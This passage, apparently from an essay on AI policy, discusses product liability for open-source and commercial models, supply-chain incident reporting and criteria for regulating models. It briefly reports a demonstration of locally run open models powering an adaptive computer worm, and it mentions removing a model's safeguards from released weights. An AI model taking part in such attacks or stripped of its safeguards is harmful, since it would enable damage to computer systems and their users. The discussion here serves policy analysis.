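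The law mostly follows this division. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects. Under the Directive, the volunteer who shared the model would owe the patient nothing, but the scribe's supplier could owe him full compensation. This seems fair, because the supplier earns money from the product and can test it for its actual use. However, a small supplier may be unable to pay, which is a reason to require insurance for risky uses.

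For similar reasons, Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They also object to laws that select models by the computing power used to train them, and would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. They are most worried by a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

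A person can misuse such a model without going through any business. The developer cannot recall the copies, the user does not want to correct them, and a reporting duty would have no effect on the user or the worm. The remaining option is to protect the possible victims, for instance by repairing the software flaws that a worm exploits. Before release, the developer could have tested how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards, and could have decided not to publish the weights.
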